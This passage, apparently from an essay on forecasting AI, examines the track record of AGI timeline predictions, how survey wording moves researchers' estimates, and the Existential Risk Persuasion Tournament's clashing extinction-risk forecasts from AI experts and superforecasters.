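The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. This does not show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and their optimism may have come before their expertise. The clustering remains after the correction in every group except the last. It suggests that many predictors chose dates a comfortable distance away, but it does not make those dates wrong. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, which may still prove close to correct.

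Armstrong and colleagues also looked at famous individual predictions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, turned out to be much closer to the truth than the researchers who proposed the 1956 conference that founded it. Those researchers had seemed far more credible than Dreyfus, who criticised their successors. The paper recommends explicit models over unaided judgement, and the record of energy forecasts supports this. For AI, though, even the most explicit models, such as Cotra's, contain a judgement about the threshold.

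### How the question changes the answer

Surveys don't depend on one person's view, but the answers change with the wording of the questions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines beating humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a long time for employers to leave cheaper and better machines unused. Many respondents may have imagined something different when they read about jobs instead of tasks.

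The framing of a survey question can change the forecast even when the definition of the event stays the same. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance, or for its chance by a particular year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimated date by 10 to 15 years.

The answers also changed quickly. Compared with a survey a year earlier, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task was 13 years sooner, and the date for full automation was 48 years sooner. Some revision was reasonable because AI had improved a great deal in between, but an answer that changes by 48 years in one year cannot have been based on much evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the researchers who choose to respond may not be typical, and that averaging does not remove a bias most respondents share.

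### A tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, was a more careful attempt to use judgement. It brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, who spent months debating and trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were still far apart:

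| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they see the history of technology differently. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has attributed his pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed".

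The tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting each other's answers, because no one would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction. This method has worked for questions about COVID-19 policy. It assumes that forecasters who put in effort get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth as well. When there is little evidence to find, forecasters may predict each other just as well by copying the last published median. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this could make estimates in later tournaments converge without anyone having learned anything.

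They would still trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because earlier research found that training in forecasting helps forecasters more than knowledge of the subject does. The tournament's short-term questions give some reason for doubt. The superforecasters' predictions for training costs were far too low, as were most of the tournament's predictions for scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI may also have underestimated its dangers.

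But these misses do not show whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because someone who expects fast progress will do well on benchmark questions when progress is fast, and will probably also expect powerful AI sooner. The extinction estimate also depends on whether people could control such a system, and questions about training costs or test scores do not measure how well a forecaster judges that.
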